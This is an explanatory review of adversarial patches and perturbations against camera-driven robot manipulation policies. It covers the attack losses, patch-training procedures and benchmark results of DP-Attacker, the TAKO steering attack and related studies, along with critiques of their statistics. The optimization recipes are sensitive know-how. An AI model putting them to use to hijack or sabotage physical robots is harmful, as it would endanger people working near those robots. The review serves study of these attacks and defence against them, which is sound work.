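# Adversarial patches, textures and distractors against camera-driven robot manipulation policies

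## How camera-driven robot policies work and what an adversarial patch is

A visuomotor policy is a single trained neural network that turns camera images, often together with the robot's joint positions, directly into motions of a robot arm. Older systems split this work into stages, in which one program locates an object such as a cup in the image, another plans a path to it, and a controller drives the motors. Visuomotor policies have let robots fold shirts and spread sauce on pizza dough, but they also make the arm's motion depend on whatever is in front of the camera.

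An adversarial patch exploits that dependence. It is a flat image whose pixels an attacker has optimized to mislead a network when the patch appears in the camera's view. The attacker can print it and leave it on the table without modifying the robot's software. Two related terms are the adversarial texture, a pattern optimized for the surface of a 3D object, and the distractor, an object in the scene that the task does not need.

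### Learning from demonstrations or from reward

Most of these policies learn by behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through a task many times while the system records images and commands, and training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded moment comes close to what the person did. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, write this as a minimization, which for a single task with a set of demonstrations $D$ is

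$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t}),\,a_t\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $o_{\le t}$ the sensor readings up to time $t$, $a_t$ the action the person took, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that grows with the mismatch between the policy's output and that action. The data sets can be small. Liu and colleagues supply 50 demonstrations per task, and Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) used 136 in *Diffusion Policy* to teach a real arm to push a T-shaped block onto a target. Such a data set contains nothing like an optimized pattern lying on the table, and the loss above doesn't constrain how the network responds to one.

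Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with a reward. In the simplest case, the reward is a function $g(s)$ that equals 1 when the scene $s$ meets the goal and 0 otherwise. The policy learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximize the expected sum of $g(s_t)$ over an attempt. A reward that arrives only at the end provides little information to learn from, which is why Liu and colleagues turned to demonstrations. Some of the attacked policies were still trained with reinforcement learning. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) attacked a policy that had learned to reach for a soup can through proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

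### One control cycle

The block-pushing robot of Chi and colleagues illustrates how a policy turns images into movement. Two cameras supply colour images of 320 by 240 pixels ten times a second, and the policy uses the latest two time steps. Each camera has its own encoder (a ResNet-18, a common image network), which compresses every image into a list of numbers that roughly preserves the position of each feature. The rest of the network uses these numbers to generate 16 future actions. The robot executes the first six, discards the other ten, and repeats the process with new images.

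The predicted sequence is called an action chunk. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used action chunks to reduce errors that build up over time. Executing more of a chunk makes motion smoother but delays the robot's reaction to surprises. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps worked best for most of their tasks. If a robot executes six actions at ten commands a second, an attack that corrupts one prediction can misdirect the arm for 0.6 seconds before a new image can correct it.

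Each action changes the scene and the camera view on which the next action depends. This cycle is the closed loop, and it allows the policy to correct for disturbances. In one demonstration, Chi and colleagues waved a hand in front of a camera for three seconds. The arm jittered but stayed on course and finished pushing the block. When they shoved the block out of place, the policy promptly pushed it back from the other side. These were single episodes, so they are weak evidence of how often the policy would recover, but they suggest that an attacker needs more than a brief disturbance.

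### Generating actions by removing noise

Demonstrations often contain several good ways to do the same thing. A person may push the T-block from the left one time and from the right the next, and a network that averaged the two would drive straight into the block. A diffusion policy avoids the average by sampling. Diffusion Policy, the method of Chi and colleagues, starts from a chunk $A_t^K$ of pure random numbers and refines it $K$ times:

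$$A_t^{k-1} = \alpha\Big(A_t^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\Big).$$

The network $\varepsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise still present in the chunk. The update subtracts a portion $\gamma$ of that estimate, adds a little fresh noise of size $\sigma$, and rescales the result by $\alpha$. The values of $\gamma$, $\sigma$ and $\alpha$ follow a fixed schedule in $k$. After the last step, $A_t^0$ is a usable sequence of actions.

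Training needs no long chain of this kind. The procedure takes a recorded chunk $A_t^0$, picks a random step $k$, adds noise $\varepsilon^k$ of the matching strength, and penalizes the network for misjudging what was added:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(\varepsilon^k,\; \varepsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^0+\varepsilon^k, k)\Big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error.

The camera image enters both formulas only through the encoder's output, $O_t$, which conditions the denoising. Each denoising step changes the actions but not the image features, so the encoder runs once per cycle regardless of the number of steps. Chi and colleagues used 100 steps in simulation and 10 to 16 on hardware, where 10 steps took about 0.1 seconds. They trained the encoder together with the rest of the policy.

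An attack on the pixels affects every denoising step, because each step uses the same corrupted $O_t$. But the same image produces different action chunks from different starting noise, so the attacker has to shift a whole distribution of actions. Computing how the final actions depend on the pixels also requires tracing the calculation back through the entire denoising chain. Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) avoided this in *Diffusion Policy Attacker* by attacking the noise prediction itself.

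A flow-matching policy also begins with noise, but it learns a velocity field $v_\theta$ and follows it to the finished chunk in a few steps, $A^{\tau+\delta}=A^{\tau}+\delta\,v_\theta(A^{\tau},o)$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1. It adds no fresh noise between steps. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses ten such steps to produce 50 actions from two or three camera images, a written instruction and the joint angles.

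A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large visuomotor policy that also takes a written instruction and starts from a network pretrained on images and text from the internet. The seven-billion-parameter model in *OpenVLA* (2024) divides each of seven action dimensions into 256 bins and outputs the chosen bin for each as a token, much as a language model outputs a word. π0 instead adds a separate flow-matching module to its language model to generate actions.

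### From adversarial examples to patches

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually imperceptibly, so that a network gets it wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines this precisely with a set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted alterations. Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a network with weights $\theta$, the attacker looks for the $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$ that maximizes the loss $L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$. $\mathcal{S}$ often allows each pixel to change by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255.

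The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which here climbs the loss:

$$x^{i+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{i} + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{i}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss. Every pixel moves by a step $\eta$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ maps the result to the nearest permitted image. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five test images per data set and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. From this they proposed that PGD is about the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

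For a patch, the set $\mathcal{S}$ allows any colours inside a small region and no changes outside it. The projection then only clips pixel values to the range that a printer can reproduce and an image file can store. It becomes harder to make the attack work after printing, because the attacker does not know the distance, angle or lighting at which the camera will record the patch.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by optimizing the average effect over many simulated conditions. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wrote the objective for a patch $p$ and a desired wrong label $\hat{y}$ as

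$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T,\;l\sim L}\Big[\log \Pr\big(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\Big].$$

The operator $A$ rotates and scales the patch according to $t$ and pastes it into image $x$ at location $l$ (here $L$ is the set of locations, no longer the loss). In practice, each step samples a handful of images and transformations and updates the patch using their average gradient. Averaging over the images $x$ makes the patch universal, meaning it should work in scenes the attacker never photographed.

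*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), which introduced EOT, reports that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object, which makes the pattern harder to keep subtle. Optimizing over a chosen range also does not guarantee that the pattern will work outside it.

### The years before 2024

Before the work of Athalye and colleagues, adversarial images were thought to lose their effect when the page was tilted slightly. To address this, their 2018 conference paper treated the rendering of a three-dimensional object as one more transformation. For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of the surface texture's pixels plus a constant, so gradients are easy to compute through the renderer. The researchers printed a turtle with a texture optimized to make an image classifier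 label it a rifle, and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82% of the photos, something else wrong in 16%, and a turtle in 2%. A baseball optimized to be labelled an espresso was less successful, at 59%.

Brown and colleagues dropped the requirement that the object look normal. When they put a printed sticker beside a banana on a table, a classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They argued that a classifier must give one label to a picture containing several objects, so it learns to go by the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object. But their physical tests were limited. The patch worked on a commercial recognition app it had not been built for, but only when it filled a good part of the picture.

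Researchers were slow to test physical attacks on robots. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tested printed perturbations on a physical robot controlled by a learned policy. They report being the first to do so. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*, Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) used a patch to attack an industrial arm that takes cards from people's hands. A camera on the gripper sent images to YOLO v3, a widely used object detector, and a separate program closed the gripper once the detected card had stayed in one place for two seconds. The attack therefore had to work consistently over many frames, so Jia and colleagues trained the patch on 50 photographs, placing it at random positions and sizes.

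In 40 physical trials, patches meant only to throw off the detected location of the card succeeded in 18 of 20. Patches meant to make the gripper close on the person's hand succeeded in 5 of 20, and in the other 15 the gripper still missed the card. With so few trials, 5 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The attackers also knew both the detector's weights and the program's decision rule. More important for later work, the detector output explicit coordinates and confidence scores that the attackers could push up or down. A visuomotor policy has no such intermediate outputs between the image and the motion.

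### Why a policy is a different target

An attack on a classifier succeeds once one image gets a wrong label, but an attack on a robot policy has to disrupt a rollout, meaning one complete attempt at a task. Chi and colleagues' real-world block-pushing runs lasted about 23 seconds on average, or about 38 separate predictions at 0.6 seconds per chunk. The patch has to spoil many of those predictions, or the few that matter most, such as the one that closes the gripper. Actions are also continuous, so the attacker has no wrong label to aim for. A deviation of a few millimetres may be corrected at the next prediction, or it may ruin a grasp.

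The views themselves are the deeper difference. In the EOT objective the attacker fixes the distribution of transformations in advance. Under a policy, the state of the scene follows from the last action, the action followed from the last image, and the image contained the patch:

$$o_t = \mathrm{camera}(s_t, p),\qquad a_t=\pi(o_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=\mathcal{T}(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ stands for the physics of the scene. So the patch partly determines the angles from which the camera will record it. If an attacker optimizes on frames from successful runs and the patch works, the arm wanders off to places from which none of those frames came. Lee and colleagues met this problem by drawing their training viewpoints from short rollouts under the current version of the pattern.

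Four factors separate this setting from a photograph on a screen:

- **Camera motion.** A wrist camera, mounted near the gripper, travels with the arm, so that a patch on the table grows, tilts and slides out of the frame during a single reach, while a fixed camera keeps a stationary patch at a constant size and angle.
- **Lighting.** Lamps, shadows, glare and the printer's inks all shift the colours away from those the attacker optimized.
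- **Occlusion.** The arm, the gripper and whatever it carries pass in front of the patch and hide parts of it at moments the attacker does not choose.
- **Closed loop.** Because each action changes the next image, the policy may undo a deviation, or the deviation may carry the arm into situations that its training never covered.

The policies' inputs limit a patch in two more practical ways. Many of the networks use very small images. The simulated tasks of Chi and colleagues mostly use images of 84 by 84 pixels, so a square patch covering 5% of the area is about 19 pixels wide, too coarse for fine detail. Some policies, such as π0, also read joint positions, which a patch cannot falsify.

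### Benchmarks, access and controls

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, which Liu and colleagues built to study how robots keep learning new tasks. Attackers have since adopted it as a common benchmark. In November 2026, *One Patch, Many Policies* evaluated its patches on five policies across the same four LIBERO suites, each with ten simulated, language-instructed tasks.

| Suite | What changes from task to task |
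|---|---|
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls goes on the plate, told apart only by location |
| Object | The object to pick up and place |
| Goal | The goal alone; objects and layout stay the same |
| Long | Varied tasks, each with a longer sequence of steps |

The simulator checks conditions such as "the bowl is on the plate" and ends the rollout as a success when all of them hold. The success rate is the share of rollouts that end in success.

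Attack success rate is harder to interpret. Some studies count every failed rollout as a successful attack, so a policy that fails one time in five without any patch would show a 20% success rate even if the patch had no effect. Lee and colleagues avoid this by starting only from positions where the unattacked policy can succeed. They also report separately how often the robot goes to the attacker's object, which is a much more demanding test than failure alone. Small samples add uncertainty, and with 50 rollouts a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

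An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target network's weights and gradients, which PGD and EOT both need. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks these and usually optimizes the patch on a surrogate policy, a network they can inspect, in the hope that it also works on the target. Brown and colleagues tested transfer by training a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. Transferred attacks are normally weaker: an image classifier that Mądry and colleagues had hardened against attack kept 46% accuracy under white-box attack and 64% under transferred attacks. The distinction is less sharp for robots because OpenVLA's weights and training code are public, so attackers can develop patches on a model closely related to any policy adapted from it.

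Any object placed in front of a camera hides part of the scene, and a policy may fail for that reason alone. The random-patch control measures this effect with a patch of the same size and position but random content. Only the harm beyond that level is due to the optimized pattern. Brown and colleagues used a stricter variant, an ordinary picture of a toaster, which fooled the classifiers far less often than optimized patches of the same size. A robot study that compares its patch only with an empty table cannot separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of placing any object there.

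## Patches against Diffusion Policy in simulation

Research on patches against diffusion policies began in 2024 with DP-Attacker, a method by Chen and colleagues. They attacked networks that Chi and colleagues had released for a set of simulated tasks, assuming white-box access to the weights and the training demonstrations. DP-Attacker can produce an image-wide perturbation, which changes every pixel slightly and requires access to the camera signal, or a patch, which lies on the simulated table in view of the cameras.

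Four tasks matter most here. In Lift, the arm raises a small cube. In Can, it moves a drink can from one bin to another, and in Square, it fits a square nut over a peg. In Toolhang, the hardest of the four, it inserts an L-shaped bar into a base and then hangs a tool on the bar's tip. Chi and colleagues had trained two policies for each task, one with a convolutional network (CNN) as its denoiser and one with a transformer.

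### Attacking the noise prediction

The obvious way to attack a policy is to push its final actions away from a chunk $A_t^*$ known to be good, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{end-to-end}} = -\big\|\pi_\theta(\mathcal{P}(I_t)) - A_t^*\big\|^2,$$

where $I_t$ is the camera image and $\mathcal{P}$ adds the perturbation or pastes in the patch. The gradient of this loss has to pass back through every denoising step. With 100 steps, a single update of the pixels takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes through the denoiser, and PGD repeats this for dozens of updates. Each gradient also reflects only one random starting chunk, and the policy will draw a different one when it runs.

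Chen and colleagues returned to the loss that trained the policy in the first place. The attacker adds noise to a good chunk, as in training, but keeps the weights frozen and adjusts the pixels so that the denoiser estimates this noise less accurately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{untargeted}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{k}\Big\|\varepsilon_\theta\big(E(\mathcal{P}(I_t)),\,A_t^*+\varepsilon^k,\,k\big)-\varepsilon^k\Big\|^2.$$

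Here $E$ is the image encoder, $k$ is a randomly chosen denoising step, and $\varepsilon^k$ is noise of the strength used at that step. The attacker minimizes the loss, so the minus sign makes the prediction error grow. The good chunk comes from the demonstrations or, if the attack runs live, from the policy's own output on the unaltered image. Each update now needs only one pass through the denoiser, however long the full chain is.

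For a targeted attack, a chunk of the attacker's choice replaces the good one and the sign flips:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{targeted}} = \mathbb{E}_{k}\Big\|\varepsilon_\theta\big(E(\mathcal{P}(I_t)),\,A_t^{\text{target}}+\varepsilon^k,\,k\big)-\varepsilon^k\Big\|^2.$$

With the network's weights fixed, minimizing this objective finds pixels that make the denoiser treat the target as if it were the demonstrated action. Each denoising step then removes whatever differs from the target.

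Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on Lift with the transformer policy, using perturbations that covered the whole image rather than patches. They computed a new perturbation for each prediction, with 50 PGD updates and a limit of 3% of the brightness range per pixel. The policy succeeded in every rollout both without an attack and under random noise.

| Path of the gradient | Untargeted: time, success rate | Targeted: time, success rate |
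|---|---|---|
| Full denoising chain | about 70 s, 1.00 | about 67 s, 0.52 |
| Chain shortened to 8 steps | about 6.5 s, 0.90 | about 5.8 s, 0.24 |
| Noise prediction (DP-Attacker) | about 1.8 s, 0.62 | about 1.3 s, 0.02 |

The speed advantage is expected, because each update takes less computation. The advantage in strength did not appear in a second comparison on PushT, a two-dimensional version of the block-pushing task. There, all three targeted attacks lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.11 and differed only in time (44.6, 4.3 and 1.5 seconds). Chen and colleagues suspect that the randomness of sampling makes the final actions a poor target, but PushT policies also sample randomly, and the attacks were equally strong on them. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) later optimized patches through the complete sampler, which is practical when the attacker prepares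 them in advance.

The gap between the targeted and untargeted columns is also large. This may be because the untargeted loss rewards noise errors in any direction, so errors at different steps can partly cancel, while a target pushes every step in the same direction. The target here was extreme, with every action dimension set to 1 on the policy's normalized scale. When Chen and colleagues instead targeted a specific point in space and doubled the pixel limit to 6%, the predicted gripper positions in the Can task came within about 5 cm of that point.

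Even 1.3 seconds is too slow for a live attack on a real arm. Chi and colleagues' block-pushing robot makes a new prediction every 0.6 seconds, whereas a simulator can pause while the attack is computed. An attacker can avoid the problem by computing one fixed perturbation beforehand, and in simulation this often worked. A fixed image-wide pattern reduced the transformer policy's success rate from 0.92 to 0.08 on Can and from 0.92 to 0 on Square. With a patch, the attacker also doesn't need to break into the camera feed.

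### Training the patch

The patch starts as random noise. One update then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 64 camera frames from the demonstrations, each with the action chunk recorded at that moment.
2. For each frame, draw a random affine transform, a denoising step $k$ and the noise to add to the chunk.
3. Transform the patch and paste it over the frame.
4. Run the encoder and denoiser on the result, and measure how badly they predict the added noise.
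5. Move every patch pixel by 0.0001 in the direction that raises this error, and clip it to the valid range from 0 to 1.

Chen and colleagues repeated this for ten passes through the data. The method is EOT with the noise-prediction loss in place of a classifier's label. The transforms shift the patch by up to 40% of the image in each direction, rotate it by up to 45 degrees and shear it by up to 50 degrees. The scale stays at 1, so the optimization never covers patches that look larger or smaller. For Can, Lift and Square, the patch is 17 by 17 pixels in an 84-by-84 image, about 4% of its area.

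They trained the patch using only the side camera's view, although the policies also use a gripper camera. For the test, they applied the patch as the surface texture of a thin box, 6 cm square, and placed the box at random on the simulated table. In Toolhang, they restricted it to the top left, where the side camera could capture it. The simulator rendered the box for all the cameras, so the arm could cover the patch and the gripper camera could move closer to it, which had not happened in training.

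The results below are success rates over 50 rollouts. Chen and colleagues tested only untargeted patches.

| Task | Denoiser | No patch | Random-noise patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | CNN | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Can | Transformer | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Lift | CNN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lift | Transformer | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Square | CNN | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Square | Transformer | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
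| Toolhang | CNN | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Toolhang | Transformer | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Random-noise patches show how much damage an unfamiliar patch on the table does without any optimization. The attack's strongest result appears to be on Toolhang, where the optimized patch cuts the transformer policy's success rate from 0.86 to 0.02, but random noise alone cuts it to 0.12. That is nearly nine tenths of the drop, and the remaining difference is five rollouts out of 50. On Can, random noise has almost no effect, while the optimized patch cuts the CNN policy's success rate from 0.90 to 0.16.

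With 50 rollouts per cell, only the two Can results clearly exceed what chance could produce. The result for Square with the transformer is borderline, and in the other five rows the optimized patch's effect is statistically indistinguishable from the noise patch's. The control also doesn't measure occlusion alone, because the noise patch is a high-contrast object absent from the demonstrations and could disrupt the encoder without hiding anything the task needs.

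These numbers understate what a patch can do, and a weak patch can make a policy look robust. Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, re-tested the released patches on Can and Square with 200 simulated rollouts each and measured success rates of 0.175 and 0.680, close to the CNN rows above. Jiang then retrained the patches with a step of 0.005 instead of 0.0001, using the same number of passes through the data, and success fell to 0.025 on Can and 0.475 on Square. With the original step, a pixel needs 10,000 updates in the same direction to go from black to white, so the published patches had probably not converged. The Square result matters most because 0.475 is far below the 0.80 that Chen and colleagues found with random noise, though the two figures come from separate studies.

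### Evidence that the image encoder fails

Any visual attack has to pass through the encoder. A small change in the pixels might then become a large change in the actions because the encoder magnifies it, or because the denoiser responds too strongly to a modest change in the features.

Chen and colleagues argue that the attacks work by disturbing the image encoder. On 1,000 training images, they measured how far the encoder's output moved, as the squared distance $\|E(x)-E(x+\delta)\|^2$, under random noise and under a targeted image-wide attack with the same 3% limit. They compared the CNN policies on Can, where the attack cuts the task success rate from 0.98 to 0, and on Lift, where the rate stays at 1.00. The attack on Can moved the features far more than random noise did, and they report that attack success was associated with disturbance of the encoder.

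This is a correlation across two policies. Lift is also an easy task that tolerates imprecise motion, so its policy could succeed despite some bad actions for reasons unrelated to its encoder. The measurement covers image-wide perturbations, so it doesn't establish how a patch covering 4% of one view affects the features.

Jiang's patch experiment comes closer to a causal test. Jiang froze the denoiser and retrained only the encoder, so that patched and clean images would give similar features. Under the released patch, success on Can rose from 0.175 to 0.535. Since nothing else in the policy had changed, the encoder must account for a good part of the failure. Against the stronger patch, success with the same encoder was only 0.095, so the retraining mostly helped against a weak attack. Denoising cannot make up for corrupted features because, as Yin and colleagues point out, those features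 guide the denoising.

Transfer between the two denoisers fits this account. On Can, a patch trained on the CNN policy lowered the transformer policy to 0.42, slightly below the 0.44 achieved by the transformer's own patch. The transformer's patch lowered the CNN policy to 0.54, compared with 0.16 under the CNN's own patch. Both policies had learned from the same demonstrations, so an attacker without the target's weights would still have needed a closely related policy.

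All of this was done in simulation, although Chen and colleagues call the patches physical. They printed none, tested no defence, and did not vary the lighting when they trained the patch. An affine transform also keeps parallel edges parallel, whereas in a real camera's view across a table, the far edge of a square looks shorter than the near one. Lee and colleagues consider the changing viewpoint of a wrist camera a serious limit on such flat patches. Closed-loop control enters only at testing, because all the training frames come from successful demonstrations. The result on Can shows that the patch can still make the policy fail, but it is impossible to tell from a success rate whether the patch kept working or one early error was enough.

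### Other kinds of policy

Diffusion is only one way to learn from demonstrations. Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, attacked it alongside four alternatives, again in simulation and with white-box access. They did not use patches. Their main comparison relies on universal perturbations, in which the attacker adds one fixed, faint pattern $\delta$ to the whole of every frame:

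$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi(o+\delta),a)\big].$$

The constraint keeps the change to each pixel within $\epsilon$. For three of the policies, the choice of $\mathcal{L}$ is straightforward because the network directly outputs an action or a distribution over actions. Plain behaviour cloning predicts a single action, and the attacker increases its squared error. LSTM-GMM, a recurrent policy, outputs a mixture of Gaussians over actions, and the attacker makes the demonstrated action less likely. VQ-BeT uses a transformer to choose among discrete action codes learned from the data, and the attacker increases the error in that choice.

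Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) has no such output. Its network assigns an energy $E_\theta(o,a)$ to any pair of image and action, and the policy searches random candidates for the action with the lowest energy. To cause a plain failure, Patil and colleagues change the image so that the normally chosen action gets a higher energy. Forcing a particular action $a'$ is harder, because a random search will rarely include it among the candidates. They therefore draw a set $S$ of random actions, add $a'$ and the normal action to it, and raise

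$$\tilde p(a') = \frac{e^{-E_\theta(o+\delta,a')}}{\sum_{a\in S}e^{-E_\theta(o+\delta,a)}}.$$

Then they repeat this with new random sets of actions, because actions outside any one set might still have lower energy than $a'$.

To attack a diffusion policy, Patil and colleagues run the denoising process and, at each attacked step, push the partly denoised action chunk away from the one the clean image produces. They attack only the last steps, reasoning that the early chunks are still mostly random, and report that this saves 80% of the computation needed to attack all 100 steps. That saving is relative to the full chain, whereas DP-Attacker, which they describe as attacking the entire process, already calls the denoiser only once per update. The preference for late steps may not extend to flow matching, where *DRIFT* (2026) finds the earliest steps most vulnerable.

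The table gives success rates for Lift and target coverage for PushT. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of $\epsilon$.

| Policy | Lift: clean | Lift: noise | Lift: attacked | PushT: clean | PushT: noise | PushT: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| LSTM-GMM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| IBC | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
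| Diffusion Policy (CNN) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| VQ-BeT | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

Patil and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies are the most robust of the five. These figures barely support that claim when the attacker has the policy's weights, since the diffusion policy falls to zero on Lift, as do three of the others. IBC withstands the attack on Lift, but its numbers are unstable. Elsewhere in the paper, the attack leaves it at 0.85 on Lift and 0.63 on PushT.

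On Lift, perturbations computed separately for each frame left the diffusion policy at 0.25 and plain behaviour cloning at 0.48. An attacker who can alter each frame separately could always use the fixed pattern instead, so with the same pixel limit, both scores should have been no higher than the fixed pattern's 0.00. The per-frame search evidently missed stronger perturbations, so a ranking of policies based on it partly reflects how hard each one is to optimize against.

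The most reassuring result in the patch table is for Lift, where the patch from Chen and colleagues left success at 1.00. None of their image-wide attacks took it below 0.98, yet the other team reduced it to zero. Both teams attacked CNN diffusion policies released by Chi and colleagues, so a different loss or a larger pixel limit may explain the difference. Either way, the Lift policy is not immune to visual attack, and its perfect score under one patch is weak evidence that a better patch would fail.

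The diffusion policy resisted attacks better than the other four policies when the attacker lacked its weights. On Lift, perturbations built on the other four left it at 1.00. On PushT they lowered it to between 0.61 and 0.80, with those built on IBC and VQ-BeT doing the most harm. The diffusion policy was a better surrogate on PushT, where the perturbation built on it brought all four others down to between 0.10 and 0.27. All five use the same ResNet-18 encoder design, so sharing an encoder design is not enough for an attack to transfer. The two denoisers between which patches transferred easily also shared a training objective.

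The diffusion policy may be resilient partly because it takes in new images infrequently. On Lift, Patil and colleagues varied how many of the policy's 16 predicted actions the robot executed before taking a new image. The policy withstood the universal perturbation better when the robot executed more of them. Patil and colleagues attribute this to fewer corrupted images entering the loop, so that fewer errors accumulate. Executing more actions per image also makes the robot slower to react to real disturbances.

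It is unclear how far this comparison applies to patches. A universal perturbation stays at fixed pixel coordinates, so neither camera motion nor occlusion by the arm weakens it. It also changes every pixel slightly, whereas a patch can change a few pixels by any amount. A policy that uses information from the whole image could therefore be badly affected by a universal perturbation and hardly affected by a patch. No one has yet tested the five policies against the same printed pattern.

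## Steering a diffusion policy by switching between patches

Sending a robot to a chosen place is harder than making it drop a can, which gives the attacker no control over what the robot does next. Many patch attacks, including *DRIFT*, aim only to make the task fail. Chen and colleagues pulled a gripper's predicted position toward a chosen point, but they used a new perturbation of the whole image for every prediction.

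In June 2026, Yin and colleagues introduced Test-time Adversarial Takeover (TAKO), which aims at sustained control of the robot. The attacker prepares four patches, for forward, backward, left and right, and a person switches between them while the robot runs. Preparing the patches requires the policy's weights, but during the attack, the attacker only needs to insert a patch into each camera frame before the policy receives it.

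### One loss for each direction

For each command $c$, the attacker picks an axis of motion $d_c$ and a sign $\sigma_c$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. "Left" might be the horizontal axis with a minus sign. The patch $\delta_c$ then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_c(\delta_c) = -\,\sigma_c\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\hat a_{j,d_c}(o,\delta_c)\right],\qquad \|\delta_c\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

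Here $\hat a_{j,d_c}$ is the component along the chosen axis of the $j$-th action in the chunk that the policy generates from the patched frame $o$, and $H$ is the number of actions in the chunk. The sum is therefore the chunk's average motion along that axis. The patch pushes this average as far as possible in the chosen direction, over many frames at once.

The attacker doesn't have to specify a correct or desired chunk for any frame. The individual actions can be erratic as long as their mean shifts in the intended direction. But the loss ignores the second axis, so a patch for "left" may also push the robot up or down. The loss also sets no target size for the push, so an operator can control how long a push lasts but not how strong it is.

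Because the loss is computed on finished actions, its gradient must pass back through the whole sampler. DP-Attacker's one-step noise-prediction loss avoids this but needs a target chunk. Yin and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by using DDIM, a deterministic alternative to the standard sampler (DDPM) that can run the same trained network in ten steps or fewer instead of 100. For flow-matching policies, they trace the gradient through the few steps along the velocity field. Training one patch takes 500 updates, each on 8 frames from a pool of 1,000, and lasts about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

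At test time, the operator watches the robot and holds down a key for the desired direction. The software inserts the matching patch until the operator releases the key. The policy's next prediction then uses clean images, but the robot may already be somewhere from which it cannot finish its own task.

### The four tasks and the takeovers

TAKO's only manipulation task is PushT, the two-dimensional block-pushing simulation. The other three involve flying or driving.

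| Task | Robot and goal | Camera input | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | Simulated disc pushes a T-shaped block to a fixed pose | 2 frames from above, 96 × 96 pixels | 200 |
| DeliverDrone | Simulated quadrotor flies to a landing pad | 4 frames looking down, 96 × 96 | 100, to fine-tune an existing model |
| SimNav | Simulated agent moves through furnished rooms | 2 first-person frames, 256 × 256 | 152 |
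| RealNav | Wheeled iRobot Create 3 drives along a real corridor | 2 first-person frames, 96 × 96 | 30 |

In every task the patch is a square half as wide as the image, so it covers 25% of the view. It may change each pixel by up to 64 brightness levels out of 255, so the scene presumably still shows through.

Yin and colleagues first tested the patches without an operator. On 300 held-out frames per task, they compared the policy's actions with and without each patch and counted how often the average motion shifted in the commanded direction.

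| Sampler | PushT | DeliverDrone | SimNav | RealNav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 98.5% | 99.5% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| DDIM | 99.0% | 99.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |
| Flow matching | 99.2% | 100% | 70.3% | 97.3% |

The baseline for these figures is 50% when averaged over opposite directions, because a pattern unrelated to the command would gain on "left" whatever it lost on "right". This makes a random-patch control less important than in studies of task failure. The SimNav patches are mediocre against this baseline, though the figures for their separate directions average about 76% under flow matching, somewhat above the 70.3% in the summary.

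Four researchers then acted as operators, each running ten trials per task. In each trial, the operator tried to steer the policy to a target that only the operator could see, away from the policy's own goal. The operators succeeded in all 40 trials on every task, though a perfect score over 40 trials is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 91%.

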